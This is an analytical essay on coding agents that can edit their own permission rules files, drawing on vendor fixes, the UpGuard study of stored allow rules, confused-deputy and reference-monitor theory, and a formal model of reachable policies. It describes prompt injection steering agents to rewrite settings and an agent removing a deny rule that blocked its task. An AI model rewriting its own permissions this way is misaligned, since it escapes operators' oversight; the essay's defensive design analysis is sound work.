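A complete ban on agents editing their settings would remove this help, which gives vendors a reason not to impose one. The documentation is recent, though, so it shows only that Anthropic supports the practice now. Any influence of demand on the original design is an inference.

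### What prompts cost

Each prompt interrupts the operator, who has to read a command and decide whether it is safe. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 20, 2025) acknowledges that constant approvals slow development and can cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The prompts then give little protection, though they still take up the operator's time.

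Choosing "don't ask again" takes no more effort than choosing a plain yes, and it stores a permission that prevents every later prompt of the same kind. The operator benefits immediately, while any harm comes later, if at all. An operator who approves the same test command twenty times a day therefore has a good reason to store the answer, even if the stored rule allows more than that command.

In *Stop asking me* (2026), a user describes first trying to list every tool that Claude Code might use and write an allow pattern for each. The user advises readers to put each rule at the right level, "configure once", and stop thinking about it. This is only one person's experience, but it treats prompts as a problem to solve by configuration, which the incentives encourage.

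The best-known figure on the number of prompts comes from the October 2025 post, where Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in its internal usage. Anthropic gives no sample size, period or method, and its own staff may not work like other developers. The post also announced the sandbox, so Anthropic had an interest in reporting a large reduction.

The result also depends on how people use the sandbox. It covers only shell commands and the programs they start, so it doesn't reduce prompts for file edits or MCP tools. Operators can also keep the usual prompts for sandboxed commands, and they then avoid few or no prompts. Anthropic says the reduction was safe, but a count of prompts doesn't measure safety.

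If the figure covers all prompts, and the sandbox removed only prompts for shell commands, then at least 84 per cent of the original prompts concerned shell commands. Operators would then have had the most reason to store rules for shell commands, for which a saved approval lasts beyond the session.

### What developers had stored

The security company UpGuard (2026) published a study of such rules on January 16. It collected 18,470 unique copies of `.claude/settings.local.json` from public GitHub repositories and counted each line as a separate permission. The table gives the share of files that allowed some common commands.

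| Allowed command | What the command does | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| `git add` | Selects changes for the next commit | 32.6% |
| `find` | Searches for files | 29.0% |
| `git commit` | Records changes in the repository | 24.5% |
| `rm` | Deletes files | 22.2% |
| `curl` | Sends data to the web or downloads it | 21.3% |
| `git push` | Sends commits to a shared repository | 19.7% |
| `python` or `python3` | Runs Python programs | 14.5% |
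| `node` | Runs JavaScript programs | 14.4% |
| `bash` | Runs any shell command | 2.6% |

Only 1.1 per cent of the files had any deny rules. UpGuard concluded that a significant share of developers "prioritize convenience over long-term security".

Some of this pattern comes from the product. UpGuard notes that Claude Code proposes the rule to save, which can cover a command with any arguments. A developer may accept it without thinking about how broad it is. The prompt also offers no way to save a deny rule, so a file built from saved approvals will contain only allow rules. UpGuard did not collect user settings or the shared project file, where developers may have put deny rules, so the 1.1 per cent is not the share of developers who use them.

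The figure for `find` probably sounds worse than it is. UpGuard counts the command as dangerous because it can run other programs, but in May 2026 Anthropic said that a general rule for `find` does not cover using it to run programs or delete files. If this was already true in January, the rule allowed little beyond searching. The Python and Node.js figures are more worrying because those rules let the agent run any program it writes in either language.

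A larger problem is that the sample may not be representative. Claude Code normally keeps the local file out of git, so a published copy is unusual. The developer may have created it by hand or committed it by mistake. UpGuard acknowledges that developers don't usually commit these files and presumes that these developers did because the files contained no passwords. People who publish their local settings may be less careful than others, which would make the shares too high. The shares could also be too low, because developers who turn off all prompts have no approvals to save and may have no such file.

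UpGuard also sometimes calls files "users", although one developer can have many projects. The files don't show whether the agent ran in an isolated container, or whether a rule came from a prompt, the developer or the agent. UpGuard is a security vendor, so it benefits from alarming results. Its study is still good evidence that thousands of projects had broad stored permissions, but it can't show what is typical of people who use Claude Code.

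### Oversight or deliberate choice?

Vendors may have carried over the editors' design without noticing what adding an agent changed. Embrace The Red had called the weakness easy to overlook, which fits with Microsoft, Cursor and AWS fixing their products rather than defending the behaviour. Cursor checked edits but not new files, which suggests that its developers had seen only part of the danger.

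The way editors handle trust could explain such a mistake. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* compares Claude Code's trust dialog with VS Code's approach, in which the developer decides whether to trust a folder before the program gets broader access. The developer is deciding whether to trust the people who wrote the folder's contents. This works well if only the developer changes the folder afterwards, but an agent keeps writing there, and prompt injection can make it write what an attacker wants.

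The other reading is that vendors accepted the risk for convenience, under a threat model that trusted the workspace. A threat model states which attacks a product is meant to resist. Anthropic has taken a position close to this. According to *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by the security company Adversa AI, Anthropic regards accepting the trust dialog as consent to the full project configuration, and it declined Adversa AI's report as outside its threat model. Adversa AI did not dispute the scope of that threat model, but argued that the dialog failed to tell users what they were agreeing to.

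Anthropic doesn't apply this position to everything in a folder. It says the servers in a project's MCP file have their own approval prompt, in addition to the trust dialog.

Some evidence suggests that convenience also mattered at GitHub. The Stack, reporting on GitHub's August 2025 account, explained that supposedly safe tools run without confirmation because constant approvals would make the system tedious. For unfamiliar repositories, GitHub pointed users to VS Code's Workspace Trust feature. Amp also favoured convenience when it argued against restricting file edits.

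These statements don't settle why the settings were put where the agent could write them. Anthropic's statement is about configuration already in a project, while GitHub's and Amp's are about tools and edits in general. No vendor appears to have said publicly that it meant the agent to change its own permissions without approval, or that it hadn't considered that the agent could.

The most likely explanation combines the two readings. Vendors deliberately kept settings in the project and let agents edit project files with few interruptions. Both decisions were reasonable, but vendors failed to check what the two allowed together. Microsoft's fix supports this explanation, since VS Code kept its project settings file and added a confirmation before the agent could edit it. If the location had been the mistake, Microsoft would more likely have moved the approval setting elsewhere.

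Before version 2.1.257, any Claude Code settings file could set a session to start in the mode that bypasses nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic has since made Claude Code ignore that value in both project files, even in a folder the operator has trusted. The change suggests that trusting a folder did not amount to consenting to everything in its configuration.

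## Is this a confused-deputy problem?

A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from two sources and uses one where it should have used the other. People who write about AI security often apply the term to agents, and it fits one part of a coding agent, the harness, fairly well. Whether an agent that edits its own rules counts as a confused deputy depends on the definition.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

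The term comes from an accident that Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. The accident happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, which was in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file where the compiler would write debugging output.

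Tymshare also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so its programmers made the compiler record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. They built the file's name into the compiler. To let the compiler write to STAT, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to files in its own directory.

SYSX also contained BILL, the file of billing information. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the licence. The debugging output then replaced the billing information.

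Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. The user who ran it lent it their authority, and the licence gave it authority over SYSX. Its programmers meant it to use the user's authority for debugging output and the licence for statistics. But the compiler couldn't specify which authority a request to the operating system relied on, so the licence covered the debugging output too.

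The debugging code was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became wrong when Tymshare added the licence, which had nothing to do with debugging. To notice the problem, someone would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy rejects three versions of a fix in which the compiler checks the file name. Refusing every file in another directory would stop users from sending output to places they may use. Refusing SYSX would block people with legitimate access to it, and the directory didn't yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing only BILL would leave other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and someone might have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

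Tymshare instead let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, which Hardy calls switching hats. The compiler could now open the debugging file on the user's authority alone, so a request for BILL would fail. This worked for the compiler, but some applications needed more than two authorities, and the method did not extend easily to authority over things other than files. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors" when Hardy last wrote them down.

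Access lists, which record who may use each file, don't solve the problem either. Hardy leaves the proof as an exercise but hints that STAT needs protection too. If the lists let the compiler write to STAT but not to BILL, the billing information would be safe, but a user could still name STAT as the debugging file and destroy the statistics.

Hardy's solution is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names an object and authorizes its use. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would give it another for the debugging file. The compiler would have to choose one of them for each write, and that choice would determine both where the data went and whose authority allowed it. A user without a capability for BILL could not make the compiler write to it just by naming the file. Hardy had a commercial interest in this conclusion because he worked for Key Logic, whose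 KeyKOS operating system was based on capabilities.

### Is the harness or the model the deputy?

The hypothetical agent described earlier is the easiest to compare with the compiler. Its harness reads permission rules from a file in the workspace, and the agent is allowed to edit any file there. Either the harness or the model could be the deputy.

| Tymshare's accident | Harness as deputy | Model as deputy |
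|---|---|---|
| The compiler | The harness, which carries out tool calls | The model, which proposes tool calls |
| The user | The model | Whoever wrote the text the model reads |
| The user's own authority | Permission to edit files in the workspace | None |
| The home files licence | The developer's account, which can write to all the developer's files | The tools the operator lets the model use |
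| The name the user supplied | The path in an edit call | An instruction in the text |
| The file that needed protection | The rules file | The rules file |

If the harness is the deputy, it serves both the operator and the model. It writes to the rules file for the operator when it saves an approval, and to project files for the model when it carries out edit calls. When an edit call names the rules file, the harness opens it like any other project file. The operating system checks only the developer's account, so it can't distinguish this edit from one the harness makes for the operator.

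In this mapping, the rules file resembles STAT more than BILL, because the harness writes to it as part of its own work. Removing the harness's access would stop it from saving approvals, just as revoking the compiler's licence would have stopped it from recording statistics.

The model can be seen as a confused deputy because the operator has given it tools, and a stranger's text gets it to use them on the rules file. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, takes this view of prompt injection in general in his December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data because it only predicts the next piece of text, so he calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He says developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a model they can only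 reduce the risk and limit the damage.

The harness fits the role of confused deputy better than the model does. Treating the model as the deputy explains how a stranger's text can lead to a harmful tool call, but it would explain a deleted source file equally well. Treating the harness as the deputy explains why the rules file was exposed. It also leads to a remedy in ordinary program code, as in Hardy's story. VS Code's fix, for example, was to require confirmation before the edit. David C similarly recommends concentrating on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

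*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) also treats the harness as the deputy. It examined LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which are all toolkits for building agents. All three let developers choose which tools a model can call, but by default none checked the values in a call against a policy before running it. In a demonstration with a mock merchant, LangChain's default code checked only that the tool existed and that the call had the right format, so it changed the payout account to an attacker's. The study comes from one independent researcher, who was also testing their own remedy, and it doesn't cover coding agents. But a harness that accepts any path in the workspace lacks the same kind of check.

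Mellafe Zuvic concludes that the policy must be stored where the model can neither change nor influence it, and that a design in which the model expands its own permissions would be "circular". Under the study's strict version of this requirement, no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly, and the policy may not change during a conversation. These conditions would rule out saved approvals that take effect immediately, and also the deny rules that Claude Code originally wrote at Bosch's request.

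The history of coding agents also resembles the compiler's in some ways. VS Code's reloading of settings became unsafe only when the agent was added, just as the debugging code became unsafe only after a later addition. The lists of protected paths in current products are name checks of the kind Hardy rejected, and Roo Code had to extend its protection more than once as people found more files that needed it. His objection that such checks block legitimate requests is weaker here, because a harness can ask the operator instead of refusing.

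### Does the case meet the definitions?

Tymshare's user had some authority of their own, and the compiler was supposed to write debugging output wherever that user was entitled to write. Whoever wrote a malicious web page has no authority on the developer's machine. A coding agent that reads the page receives instructions from both the page and the operator, but its authority comes only from the operator.

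David C repeats a suggestion from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. If a stranger has no authority on the machine, a model reading the stranger's web page would then have no privileges there either. This could work for an assistant that only summarises email, but it would severely limit a coding agent, which has to read other people's code and documentation and then edit files.

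Definitions differ on whether the stranger's lack of authority matters. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines a deputy as a program that must manage authorities from multiple sources. A deputy is confused when someone manipulates it into using its authority inappropriately. Prompt injection involves manipulation, but the model has authority from only one source, so it doesn't meet this definition of a deputy. In David C's description, a privileged component typically makes a request on behalf of a less privileged attacker, which would include an attacker with no privileges.

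*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) formally defines a program as free of confused-deputy attacks if, for each storage location an attacker wants to change, the attacker either cannot affect the final value or could have written that value directly. Injected text that determines what the agent writes to its rules file is a confused-deputy attack under this definition, because the text's author affects the file but could not have written to it directly.

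Rajani and colleagues also allow for influence that a program's designers intend. For instance, a customer legitimately affects the billing file because the charge can depend on the size of the program they compile. The definition therefore exempts code that its designers have marked as deliberately acting on someone else's behalf. Rajani and colleagues call this endorsement. In a coding agent, the operator's approval of a specific rule change would have a similar role.

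A more recent paper, *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), defines a confused-deputy attack as one in which an authenticated user gets the agent to access something that the agent may access but the user may not. In the paper's example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access to show everyone's salary. The definition doesn't cover a coding agent that edits its own permission rules, because its operator is authorized to edit them. Under this framework, the injected edit would be indirect prompt injection, which requires an instruction from an unauthenticated source and an action that does not serve the user's task.

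If no outside text prompts the agent to edit its rules, nobody has confused the agent as a whole. Siu and colleagues have other classes for agents that go wrong by themselves. In these classes, the agent drifts from the task, pursues a goal of its own, or uses a permitted tool for something the task doesn't require. None of them clearly covers an agent that deletes a rule because the rule blocks the task. If the task includes pushing code, removing a ban on pushing helps complete it, so the edit could pass the framework's test of whether an action serves the task.

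The framework also takes the permissions as given. Siu and colleagues represent them as a graph of who may access what. In their notation, the list of authenticated users has a time index, so it can change from one step to the next, but the graph has none. The closest attack they describe is memory poisoning, in which a false record leads the agent to act as if a user had permission. That attack leaves the real permissions unchanged, whereas an edit to a rules file changes them.

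If the harness is the deputy, a case can still count as a confused-deputy problem without an outsider, because the model makes the request. In Bosch's session, the model named the settings file and the harness wrote to it. Hardy doesn't report what Tymshare's user was trying to do, but the compiler would have overwritten the billing file regardless of the user's motive.

The harness mapping has a more serious problem. Tymshare's user had no right to change BILL, but the invented agent's rules allow the model to edit any file in the workspace, so the harness gave the model no access that the rules had withheld. Most operators probably allow edits so that the agent can do its work, and never mean to let it change the rules as well. But the harness has no record of their intentions beyond the rules themselves.

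### Other diagnoses

Hardy mentions a "companion problem", the Trojan horse, which is a program that someone runs for one purpose but that uses their authority for another. This works because running a program gives it the user's authority. Miller and colleagues report that systems based on access lists normally treat a person's programs as that person, and that every such system they know of can let someone, such as a file's owner, change the file's access list. Any program the owner runs can therefore normally change those permissions too.

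The Trojan-horse diagnosis avoids the main difficulties with the confused-deputy label because it doesn't require a second source of authority or a requester who lacks permission. It covers Bosch's session as well as the prompt-injection cases. A coding agent that makes a harmful edit misuses the authority of the user who runs it, as a Trojan horse does. The name is still partly misleading, because a Trojan horse normally has a harmful purpose that its author has hidden, whereas the agent's edit comes from text it reads or from an attempt to finish the task.

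The official records use other labels. In NIST's *CVE-2025-54130* (2025), the US National Vulnerability Database's entry for the Cursor flaw, GitHub chose the label "improper authorization" and NIST chose "Other". GitHub's label accurately describes the gap in Cursor's check, but it doesn't explain which files need the check, or why a settings file needs it when a source file doesn't.

These classifications are weak evidence for any diagnosis. Cursor's MCP file had the same missing check, but GCVE's record for it lists command injection instead of improper authorization. The record classifies the flaw by what an attacker could do with it rather than by the missing check.

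In MITRE's class for confused deputies, *CWE-441*, a product passes on a request without preserving where it came from, so the request appears to come from the product. In its hardware example, MITRE recommends forwarding the original requester's identity. A harness also receives tool calls without knowing whose text led to them, but it can't apply this remedy reliably because working out which inputs caused a model's action is still an open research problem, according to Siu and colleagues. The class also concerns targets outside the product's control, whereas the permission settings belong to the product.

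MITRE adds that most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker could count as confused-deputy problems, since the vulnerable program already has the authority the attacker wants to use. Its examples include buffer overflows and SQL injection. If the label fits all of these, applying it to a coding agent does little to explain why the settings file was exposed.

Another diagnosis is that the products lacked a reference monitor, a check that covers every access, resists tampering and is small enough to verify. Cursor's check didn't cover every access, and Copilot's didn't adequately resist tampering.

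The Trojan-horse diagnosis explains the design best, because it holds whether or not an attacker is involved. Improper authorization is a more precise diagnosis for a single product, because it identifies the check the developers have to add.

### Would capabilities have helped?

Miller and colleagues trace confused deputies to ambient authority, which applies to whatever a program does without the program choosing to use it. They compare it to a door that opens for the right person without a key. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file by name, and the request succeeds or fails without the program presenting credentials. A harness on such a system has the same problem as the compiler, because it cannot indicate whether it is opening a file for the operator or for the model.

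Requiring a key for each access would help, but Miller and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't guarantee safety, because a careless program could still try every key it holds until one works. They therefore prefer systems in which nobody can refer to a resource without having the authority to use it. A malicious user then couldn't direct a deputy to a file that the user has no right to access, because the user would have no reference to that file to give the deputy.

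For a coding agent, this would mean giving the model references only to the files it needs. The harness would keep a separate reference to the rules file and use it only to save the operator's approvals. A web page could contain the path of the rules file, but the model would have no reference to that file to put in its edit call.

This works only if the operator grants access to less than the whole workspace. It is hard to know in advance which files a repair will need, so the convenient choice is to give the agent one capability for the whole workspace, including the settings file. The agent could then edit its own rules with a valid capability, and there would be no confused deputy for the capability system to prevent.

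The designers would have to leave the settings file out of the grant or move it elsewhere. Ordinary file permissions could then enforce the same division if the agent ran under a separate account. Miller and colleagues point out that capabilities let a user start a program with only part of the user's authority, which would make the division easier to set up. But Hardy warned that some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. That warning applies to coding agents because they normally run on operating systems that rely on accounts and file permissions.

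Rajani and colleagues show that even a strict capability system cannot prevent every confused-deputy attack. In their small programming language, each piece of code runs with a certain level of authority, and a program can never obtain a reference for writing to a location it isn't entitled to change. This prevents the compiler attack, because the user cannot obtain a reference to the billing file to pass on.

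Capabilities don't prevent an attack in which the deputy already has a reference to the protected resource. In Rajani and colleagues' simplest example, a trusted program copies a value from a location the attacker can write to into one the attacker can't. The attacker never names the protected location but still determines what the program puts there. They compare this to SQL injection, in which a web server passes hostile input to a database. In another of their examples, the attacker's input only determines which of two fixed values the program writes.

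Saving an approval has the same structure. The harness is allowed to write to the rules file, and it stores a rule derived from a command the model proposed. Injected text could influence that command without mentioning the rules file. The safeguard is the operator's answer to the approval prompt, which acts as an endorsement in the formal sense, though approval fatigue weakens it.

Capabilities can prevent all confused-deputy attacks in this language, but only under restrictions that Rajani and colleagues say make it useless for almost all practical purposes. Outside endorsed code, a trusted program may not start with a reference that lets it write to a location that needs protection, or find one in memory. A harness that followed these restrictions could save an approval only through code its designers had endorsed.

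They propose provenance tracking as an alternative. The system labels each value according to the least trusted source that influenced it, and refuses to write the value to a location that requires more trust. If the labels also reflect what influenced the program's choice of branch, this prevents every confused-deputy attack in their language without the restrictions. The tracking adds work each time the program runs.

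A harness can't track influence inside a model in this way. The cautious approach would be to treat everything the model writes as influenced by everything it has read. If that applied to source code, the operator would have to approve nearly every edit. Applying it only to the permission state would require far fewer approvals, because most tasks don't require changes to that state. The harness would need the operator's approval for each change the agent proposed to its own rules, including changes that no outsider had prompted.

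### What the label explains and what it leaves out

The confused-deputy label is useful mainly because it helps designers find the weak point, which is where the harness takes a file path from the model and writes to it with the developer's authority.

The confused-deputy label doesn't explain how a harness should recognise a change the operator wants. In Bosch's session, he had the authority to remove his rules, but it was unclear whether he had decided to. Separating his authority from the model's would not have determined whether an ambiguous chat message counts as a decision.

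The label also leaves out what happens after the write. Overwriting BILL destroyed information, but the compiler could still do the same things the next time someone ran it, because its permissions depended on a licence that the operating system checked and the user had not altered. In a coding agent, the model can overwrite the file that serves as the licence, so a single edit can change how the harness evaluates every later request.

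## What can a rule guarantee if the program it governs can change it?

The harness refuses an action as long as a deny rule for it stays in the settings file. If the agent can edit that file without new approval from a person, the rule guarantees much less than it appears to. Researchers worked out much of the relevant theory in the 1970s, when they worried about programs belonging to other users of a shared computer.

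### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including people who could write and run their own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out a research plan for this and assumed that some users would be malicious. These users are already authorized to use the machine, so keeping strangers out doesn't stop them. The system has to limit each program to the data and programs that its user is allowed to use.

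The study's solution is the reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use a program, a file or a device with a list of authorized uses. Anderson sets three requirements for the hardware and software that make the comparison. They must be tamper-proof, because nobody can rely on a check that someone can alter. They must run on every access, and they must be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise people can't know that the check works in all cases.

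Real systems often exempt some trusted software from the check. Anderson argues that any exempt software is part of the security mechanism, so it too must be tamper-proof and small enough to test. In GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, the hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran without that limit. The operating system was therefore part of the check. With its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

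In a coding agent, the harness does the checking, and the permission rules are the list it checks against. Anderson states the tamper-proof requirement for the mechanism, not the list, but the reason for it applies to both. A harness that works perfectly will still run a harmful command if someone has removed the rule against it.

If a coding agent's model can rewrite its permission rules without a check, it is exempt from them and becomes part of the security mechanism. It would then have to be tamper-proof and small enough to test completely. Language models are too large to test completely, and they aren't tamper-proof, because text on a web page can change what they do.

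### Who may change the rules

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) considers whether a user called O'Hara has any way to access a certain file. Checking whether the file's access list names O'Hara isn't enough, because O'Hara might be able to change the list. If not, O'Hara might be able to change who can change the list, and the same question comes up at every level above that. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that how a system handles changes to permissions matters at least as much as its initial permissions.

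"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" describes two ways to control changes to access lists. Under self control, each access list also records who may change it. This is simple but rigid. If the only person who can change the list for a budget file falls ill, a manager has no way to give a colleague access. Under hierarchical control, a higher list determines who may change each list, and a system administrator controls the top one. The manager can then give a colleague access, but nothing prevents a manager from abusing this power.

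To limit abuse, a system could give an access list a "prescript" that triggers a further step whenever someone tries to change the list. The system might log the change, delay it for a day, or hold it until a second person requests the same change or a designated person approves it. A prompt that requires the operator's approval before the agent changes a permission rule would be a prescript of this last kind.

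The hypothetical agent has no such control. Even under self control, permission to write to a file is separate from permission to change its access list, but this agent's permission to edit workspace files also lets it change its own rules.

### Discretionary and mandatory control

Under discretionary access control, the user who creates a file decides who else may use it. Mandatory access control, which Saltzer and Schroeder call nondiscretionary, imposes limits that someone else sets and the user cannot change. *The Inevitability of Failure*, a 1998 US National Security Agency paper by Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues, treats a policy as mandatory if a security administrator tightly controls both its logic and the security labels it relies on.

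NIST's *Special Publication 800-53, Revision 5* (2020), a US government catalogue of security controls, has separate entries for mandatory and discretionary access control policies. In the text reprinted by Open Security Architecture, a mandatory policy prevents someone who has access to information from "changing the rules governing access control". A discretionary policy may allow such a person to change those rules, according to the entry reproduced in Cloudaware's *AC-3(4) Access Enforcement*.

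According to Saltzer and Schroeder, people were interested in mandatory control mainly because of borrowed programs, more than disobedient employees. A company might buy a file-sorting program, which needs access to the company's data to be useful. Unless someone has audited the whole program, the company can't be sure the program won't copy the data or give somebody else access. One answer was to confine the program so that it could use the data but not authorize anyone else to use it.

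A coding agent resembles a borrowed program because it needs access to the project to be useful and the operator cannot audit the model. The operator intends a deny rule to be mandatory for the agent, but keeps it in a file under discretionary control, which any program running under the operator's account can normally change. Some operating systems later added mandatory controls that also apply to a user's own programs, but the user then needs an administrator, or at least a separate procedure, to change a rule that gets in the way.

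### Can anyone predict where permissions will lead?

The question about O'Hara becomes much harder when many users and programs can change each other's permissions. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman turned it into a mathematical problem. They represented permissions as a table called an access matrix, with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. The cell where they meet holds the subject's rights to that object, such as the right to read it or write to it.

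The matrix changes only through a fixed set of commands. Each command can first check that certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a series of basic operations, each of which adds or removes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, one command might let a file's owner give another program the right to read the file.

A command leaks a right if it puts that right into a cell that didn't already contain it. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands leads to a leak. By this definition even ordinary sharing is a leak, so Harrison and colleagues suggest first removing the subjects trusted with the right. The test then shows whether the remaining subjects could spread it further by themselves.

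They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system and every starting matrix. The proof shows that a permission system can imitate any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each position on the tape becomes a subject, and rights record the symbol there and the state of the machine. The commands reproduce the machine's moves and create a new subject whenever it needs more tape. One right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can determine for every permission system whether the right will leak.

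It may still be possible to prove a particular system safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to one about the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can still write a specific grammar and prove that it is unambiguous. They write that their result "should not dampen the spirits of those working on operating systems verification". O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results* notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in the same year whose security is decidable in time proportional to the system's size.

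Restricting the commands can also make the question answerable. One restriction is to let each command perform only a single basic operation, although Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in the proof of how hard this restricted case is, but it doesn't affect the general result. Another restriction is to remove all commands that create subjects or objects. An algorithm can then always find the answer, though it may take impractically long for a large matrix.

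The invented agent is far simpler, with five kinds of action and three possible rules for each, so it has at most 3⁵ = 243 policies. A computer could check them all almost instantly. Real harnesses allow patterns in their rules and set no fixed limit on the number of rules, so nobody could list every policy. But their designers can avoid the search by ensuring that no action that runs without approval can change the rules. The only policy the agent can then reach by itself is the one the operator wrote.

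### The stated policy and the real one

Let P be a policy, meaning the agent's whole permission state at a given moment. Let U(P) be the set of actions that run without a human decision under P. For the invented agent,

U(P) = {read a file, edit a file}.

Some of these actions may change the policy. A policy Q is reachable from P if a series of actions can turn P into Q, and each action in the series runs without a human decision under the policy in force at that moment. P is reachable from itself, because the series can be empty. Let E(P) be the union of U(Q) over every reachable policy Q:

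E(P) = ⋃ U(Q), for all Q reachable from P.

E(P) therefore contains everything the agent could come to do without a human decision. It always includes U(P), since P is one of the reachable policies. The stated policy describes the agent's actual limits only if E(P) = U(P). If E(P) is larger, the agent has a way to do something without asking anyone that the policy forbids or makes subject to approval.

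In the invented agent, one edit to the rules file can replace the policy with one that allows all five kinds of action, so E(P) contains five actions while U(P) contains two. The original policy requires the agent to ask before it runs a command and forbids it from pushing code, but permission to edit a file is enough to remove both restrictions.

The remedy is for the harness to prompt the operator before any edit to the rules file while still allowing edits to other files. Reading a file or editing ordinary code then cannot change the policy, so P is the only reachable policy and E(P) = U(P).

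This conclusion depends on counting every way to change the policy. Once the operator saves an approval for the test command, that command belongs to U(P). The agent can edit the code this command runs, and without a sandbox that code could rewrite the rules file, so E(P) again contains all five actions. Leaving something out of P, such as an editor setting that can start a program, can also make U(P) and E(P) look equal when they aren't.

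The rules can still change under this condition. A harness could let the agent add deny rules without approval, because a deny rule can't permit an action that was previously forbidden. The operator can also loosen the rules at any time. The agent can't make that decision alone, so the loosened rules count as a new stated policy.

Equality doesn't make a policy good either. If the operator allows all five actions, U(P) and E(P) both contain all five, so the rules describe the agent accurately but give no protection.

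E(P) counts everything an agent could do, however unlikely. A well-behaved model might go for years without touching its rules, and an operator may reasonably rely on that for work where mistakes do little harm. But the protection then comes from the model's behaviour rather than from the rule. The rule is meant for occasions when the model makes a mistake or follows instructions in a stranger's text, and on those occasions it may edit the rules as well.

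### Deciding a request and administering the rules

Deciding means determining whether one pending action may run, while administering means changing the rules for later actions. A wrong decision normally affects one action, but a wrong rule affects every later action it covers, often without anyone seeing another prompt.

An "always allow" answer both responds to a prompt and changes the rules. This is acceptable when the operator answers, because the operator holds both powers. But some harnesses let another party answer prompts, such as a team's approval service. In *When Answering Is Administering*, a November 2026 preprint, Fei, Fei and colleagues found that a party trusted only to answer prompts could also alter the rules.

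Older systems kept the two powers apart more carefully. Fei and colleagues recount that some role-based systems separate the right to use a role from the right to assign it to people. In System R, an early database system, only the person who granted a privilege could revoke it. Those systems assigned administrative rights explicitly, whereas in a coding agent the right to answer a prompt can include an administrative right without anyone noticing.

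Refusing every rule change from a party that answers permission prompts would be safe, but it would break legitimate "always allow" answers. Fei and colleagues therefore ask which changes a harness can accept. They call a harness safe if everything the operator's rules deny at the start stays denied after any series of accepted changes. Like the condition on E(P), this must hold in every reachable policy. The definition covers only denials because a party that answers prompts can already approve anything that requires one.

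They propose a stricter test for changes that the harness stores, to preserve the operator's prompts as well. No change may move an action from denied to prompted or allowed, or from prompted to allowed. If a harness applied this test to every change made without a human, E(P) would stay equal to U(P), because no accepted change could add to the set of actions that run without a prompt.

### What a harness can safely accept

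A hypothetical policy with three rules illustrates the theory. The harness checks deny rules first, and the operator lets an approval service answer prompts.

| Rule | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Deny reading `passwords.txt` | The operator |
| Allow writing in `drafts/` | The operator |
| Deny deleting files | The approval service |

Suppose the harness stores the rules but not who wrote them, and the service asks to remove its own rule against deleting files. The request is fair, but the stored policy would look the same if the operator had written the rule. If the harness accepts the request in the first case, it will also accept it in the second and remove the operator's restriction, so it has to refuse in both.

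By this argument, a harness with no record of authors may accept a change only if every action now denied stays denied. This rule is safe because the operator's original denials survive any number of changes. Accepting any other change is unsafe, because the policy it weakens might be the one the operator started with.

A harness that records who wrote each rule can let each party remove only its own restrictions. The approval service could then remove the rule against deleting files but not the rule about passwords, because it wrote only the first. For a removal or replacement, the harness checks only the names recorded with the affected rules and accepts the change if they all belong to the party making the request.

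The record must distinguish each party from any other party it needs protection from. If it only separates the operator from everyone else, the operator's rules are safe, but one outside service could remove a restriction that another had added. The parties must also be unable to change the record.

Judging each change only by its immediate effect would not be enough. Suppose the policy also contained the service's own copy of the operator's password rule. Removing the operator's rule would permit nothing new at first, because the copy would still apply. But the service may lift its own rules, so it could then remove the restriction entirely. The harness therefore has to preserve each author's denials separately, even when two authors have written the same rule.

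More than one check may use the same rules. Suppose a sandbox lets commands write only to folders that have an allow rule, and only `drafts/` has one. If the service adds an allow rule for `archive/`, the permission check still denies everything it denied before, but the sandbox now lets commands write to `archive/`, which it used to block. Fei and colleagues therefore count an action as denied if any check that uses the rules refuses it.

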